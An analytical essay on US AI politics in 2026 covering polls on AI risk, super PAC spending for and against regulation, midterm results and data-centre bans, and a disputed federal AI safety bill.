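Support for regulation was high a year before Coxon resigned. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll from that September in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if that slowed AI development. The wording is easy to agree with, since most people want their data to be secure, and it doesn't mention jobs or competition with China.

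Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 American adults for 13–15 September 2026, days after the resignation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same poll, the first answer said AI was already advanced enough and needed a pause, and the second said work on more powerful models should continue because they would greatly benefit humanity. Someone who was just satisfied with today's chatbots could have picked the first. Nearly half of Trump's voters also said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

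The same survey's headline was that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity. That figure combines 17% who thought it would almost certainly do so, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People can be concerned about a danger they think unlikely, so the higher figure doesn't show that fear had grown in two weeks.

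Polls that repeat a question are better evidence of change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares polls from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate Coxon's effect. It suggests the issue is becoming more partisan, which many in the movement had hoped to avoid.

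The best before-and-after measure of AI's importance to voters comes from the Democratic pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Shor reported after the resignation that it had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The rise reflects everything in the news that week, but it's good evidence that public events can raise AI's importance to voters in a way that years of briefings hadn't.

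Politicians had said little about AI in their appeals to voters. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cites a study from earlier in 2026 that found only 0.7% of Democrats' fundraising emails were substantively about AI, though the number was growing fast.

### Political money on both sides

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it helps. In August 2025 technology executives and investors launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress then founded Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules. The totals for money raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the election figures come from NDTV Profit.

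| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

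The win rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI. It also can't be sure that the candidates it backs will side with it. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules.

The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act. The attack helped him at first. Weigel (2025) noted in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores hadn't been close to the front of the field and that the attack gave him publicity. But he lost in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. One defeat in a crowded race can't show how much either side's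 money mattered, but it shows that supporters of regulation can outspend their opponents and still lose.

Some safety researchers fear that public pressure provokes organised opposition. The super PAC network Leading the Future seems to support this fear, since its founders wanted to push back against AI regulation, as Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reported. But the network chose Bores as its first target because of a law rather than a protest. Any rule that seriously inconveniences the industry is likely to provoke a reaction, whether experts or the public brought it about. The opposition can also backfire. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. After Bores lost, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he wouldn't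 give again.

Public First is a strange example of popular pressure because half of the money it had raised came from Anthropic, a frontier developer. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* quotes a campaigner who would prefer that no such groups existed but was glad that some of the money favoured regulation. Legislators who owe their seats to Anthropic may still find it harder to support a rule that the company opposes.

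### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, and voters restricted data centres in almost every vote on the issue. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* counts 44 restrictions in 45 local and state votes, while The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) counts 40 in 41. Eleven Ohio municipalities banned data centres. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoriums before the election, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

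Local campaigners quickly won these binding rules against some of the richest companies in the world. On this measure, public pressure has done far more than expert advice. But the campaigns were mostly about problems other than how firms build AI. The Conversation's writers surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and found that 65% opposed having a data centre nearby. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

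Data-centre bans may also do little to reduce catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety points out that companies can build in other states or countries, and that engineers can make models more capable without more computing power. A nationwide limit would cost companies more than local limits, but they could still move some construction abroad.

It's much less clear how AI itself affected the vote for Congress. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres and AI a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar result for data centres alone. If NBC's question combined the two, voters worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as those worried about extinction. More voters named corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress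 saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against Republicans.

An analysis in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and background. But people who disliked Trump may have turned against an industry he supported, so the finding doesn't prove that data centres changed votes.

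Politicians' beliefs about why a candidate lost may matter more than voters' actual reasons. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated a Republican senator whom he called "the face of data centers". A Republican campaign memo had warned that if data centres were blamed for a defeat, politicians across the country would "not go near the next one". Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that neither AI network had much to do with such results, because both had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election.

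### When campaigners and researchers want different things

A dispute in June 2026 showed a drawback of broad alliances. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophe were adequate and whether they followed their own policies. It would also have given the federal testing institute $100 million a year. Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet.

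In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, so several safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety measures and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

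Leicht traces this to the alliance that had defeated an earlier attempt to block state laws. The alliance included child safety groups, trade unions, and left-wing and right-wing populists. Most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier AI. He worries that politicians who want to try a new approach to AI safety will now expect advertisements against them.

The safety groups had a reasonable case for waiting. States had passed the only American laws on the subject, and the election might bring a better offer. House Democrats were also unwilling to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, so the draft would probably have failed anyway. Democrats then won a larger majority than anyone had predicted, which makes the decision to wait look better. But Trump can still veto a strong bill, and Wiblin doubts that supporters could find the 67 senators and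 290 representatives needed to override him.

People who want a broader movement think that everyday worries about AI can lead to worry about humanity's survival. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First said that people talk about jobs and household bills because they feel these now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Shor's poll offers some evidence for this, as 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses and 64% thought it was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little, both headlined a Washington forum on AI in September. But an alliance that agrees AI companies are too powerful can still split over whether to accept a particular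 bill.

### How pressure and research depended on each other

Public pressure has mostly achieved more when it could draw on research and expert advice, and they have mostly achieved more when there was public pressure. Coxon decided on his own to resign, but then asked friends and members of the safety community for advice. Researchers at nonprofits spread his message within hours or days. People who had been giving the same warning for years were probably glad to hear it from somebody new, which is a simpler explanation than the coordinated plot that some opponents allege.

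Congress also turned to the field's experts once the public was paying attention. METR's president, Apollo Research's chief executive and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo all testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September. A sympathetic viewer quoted by Mowshowitz was surprised by how many senators understood the technical terms and how much they agreed across party lines. Two of the new members of the House, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had already designed state AI laws, Wiener with the safety movement's help.

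Public pressure and expert advice each achieved less alone than together. Expert advice produced Britain's testing institute and Biden's executive order with little public pressure, but few voters objected when Trump revoked the order. Local campaigners stopped data centres without much help from AI researchers, but this may not make any model safer.

Public pressure and research compete for donors' money. But if each makes the other more effective, the former staff of the Center for AI Policy have a better argument than the claim that lobbying beats research. They can argue that a field with many researchers and few advocates wastes some of its research, because nobody takes it to the people who could use it. A field with large crowds but no draft laws would likewise waste some of its public pressure.

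Before it closed, the centre drafted a model law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiblin thinks such protections might now win enough votes from both parties to override a veto.
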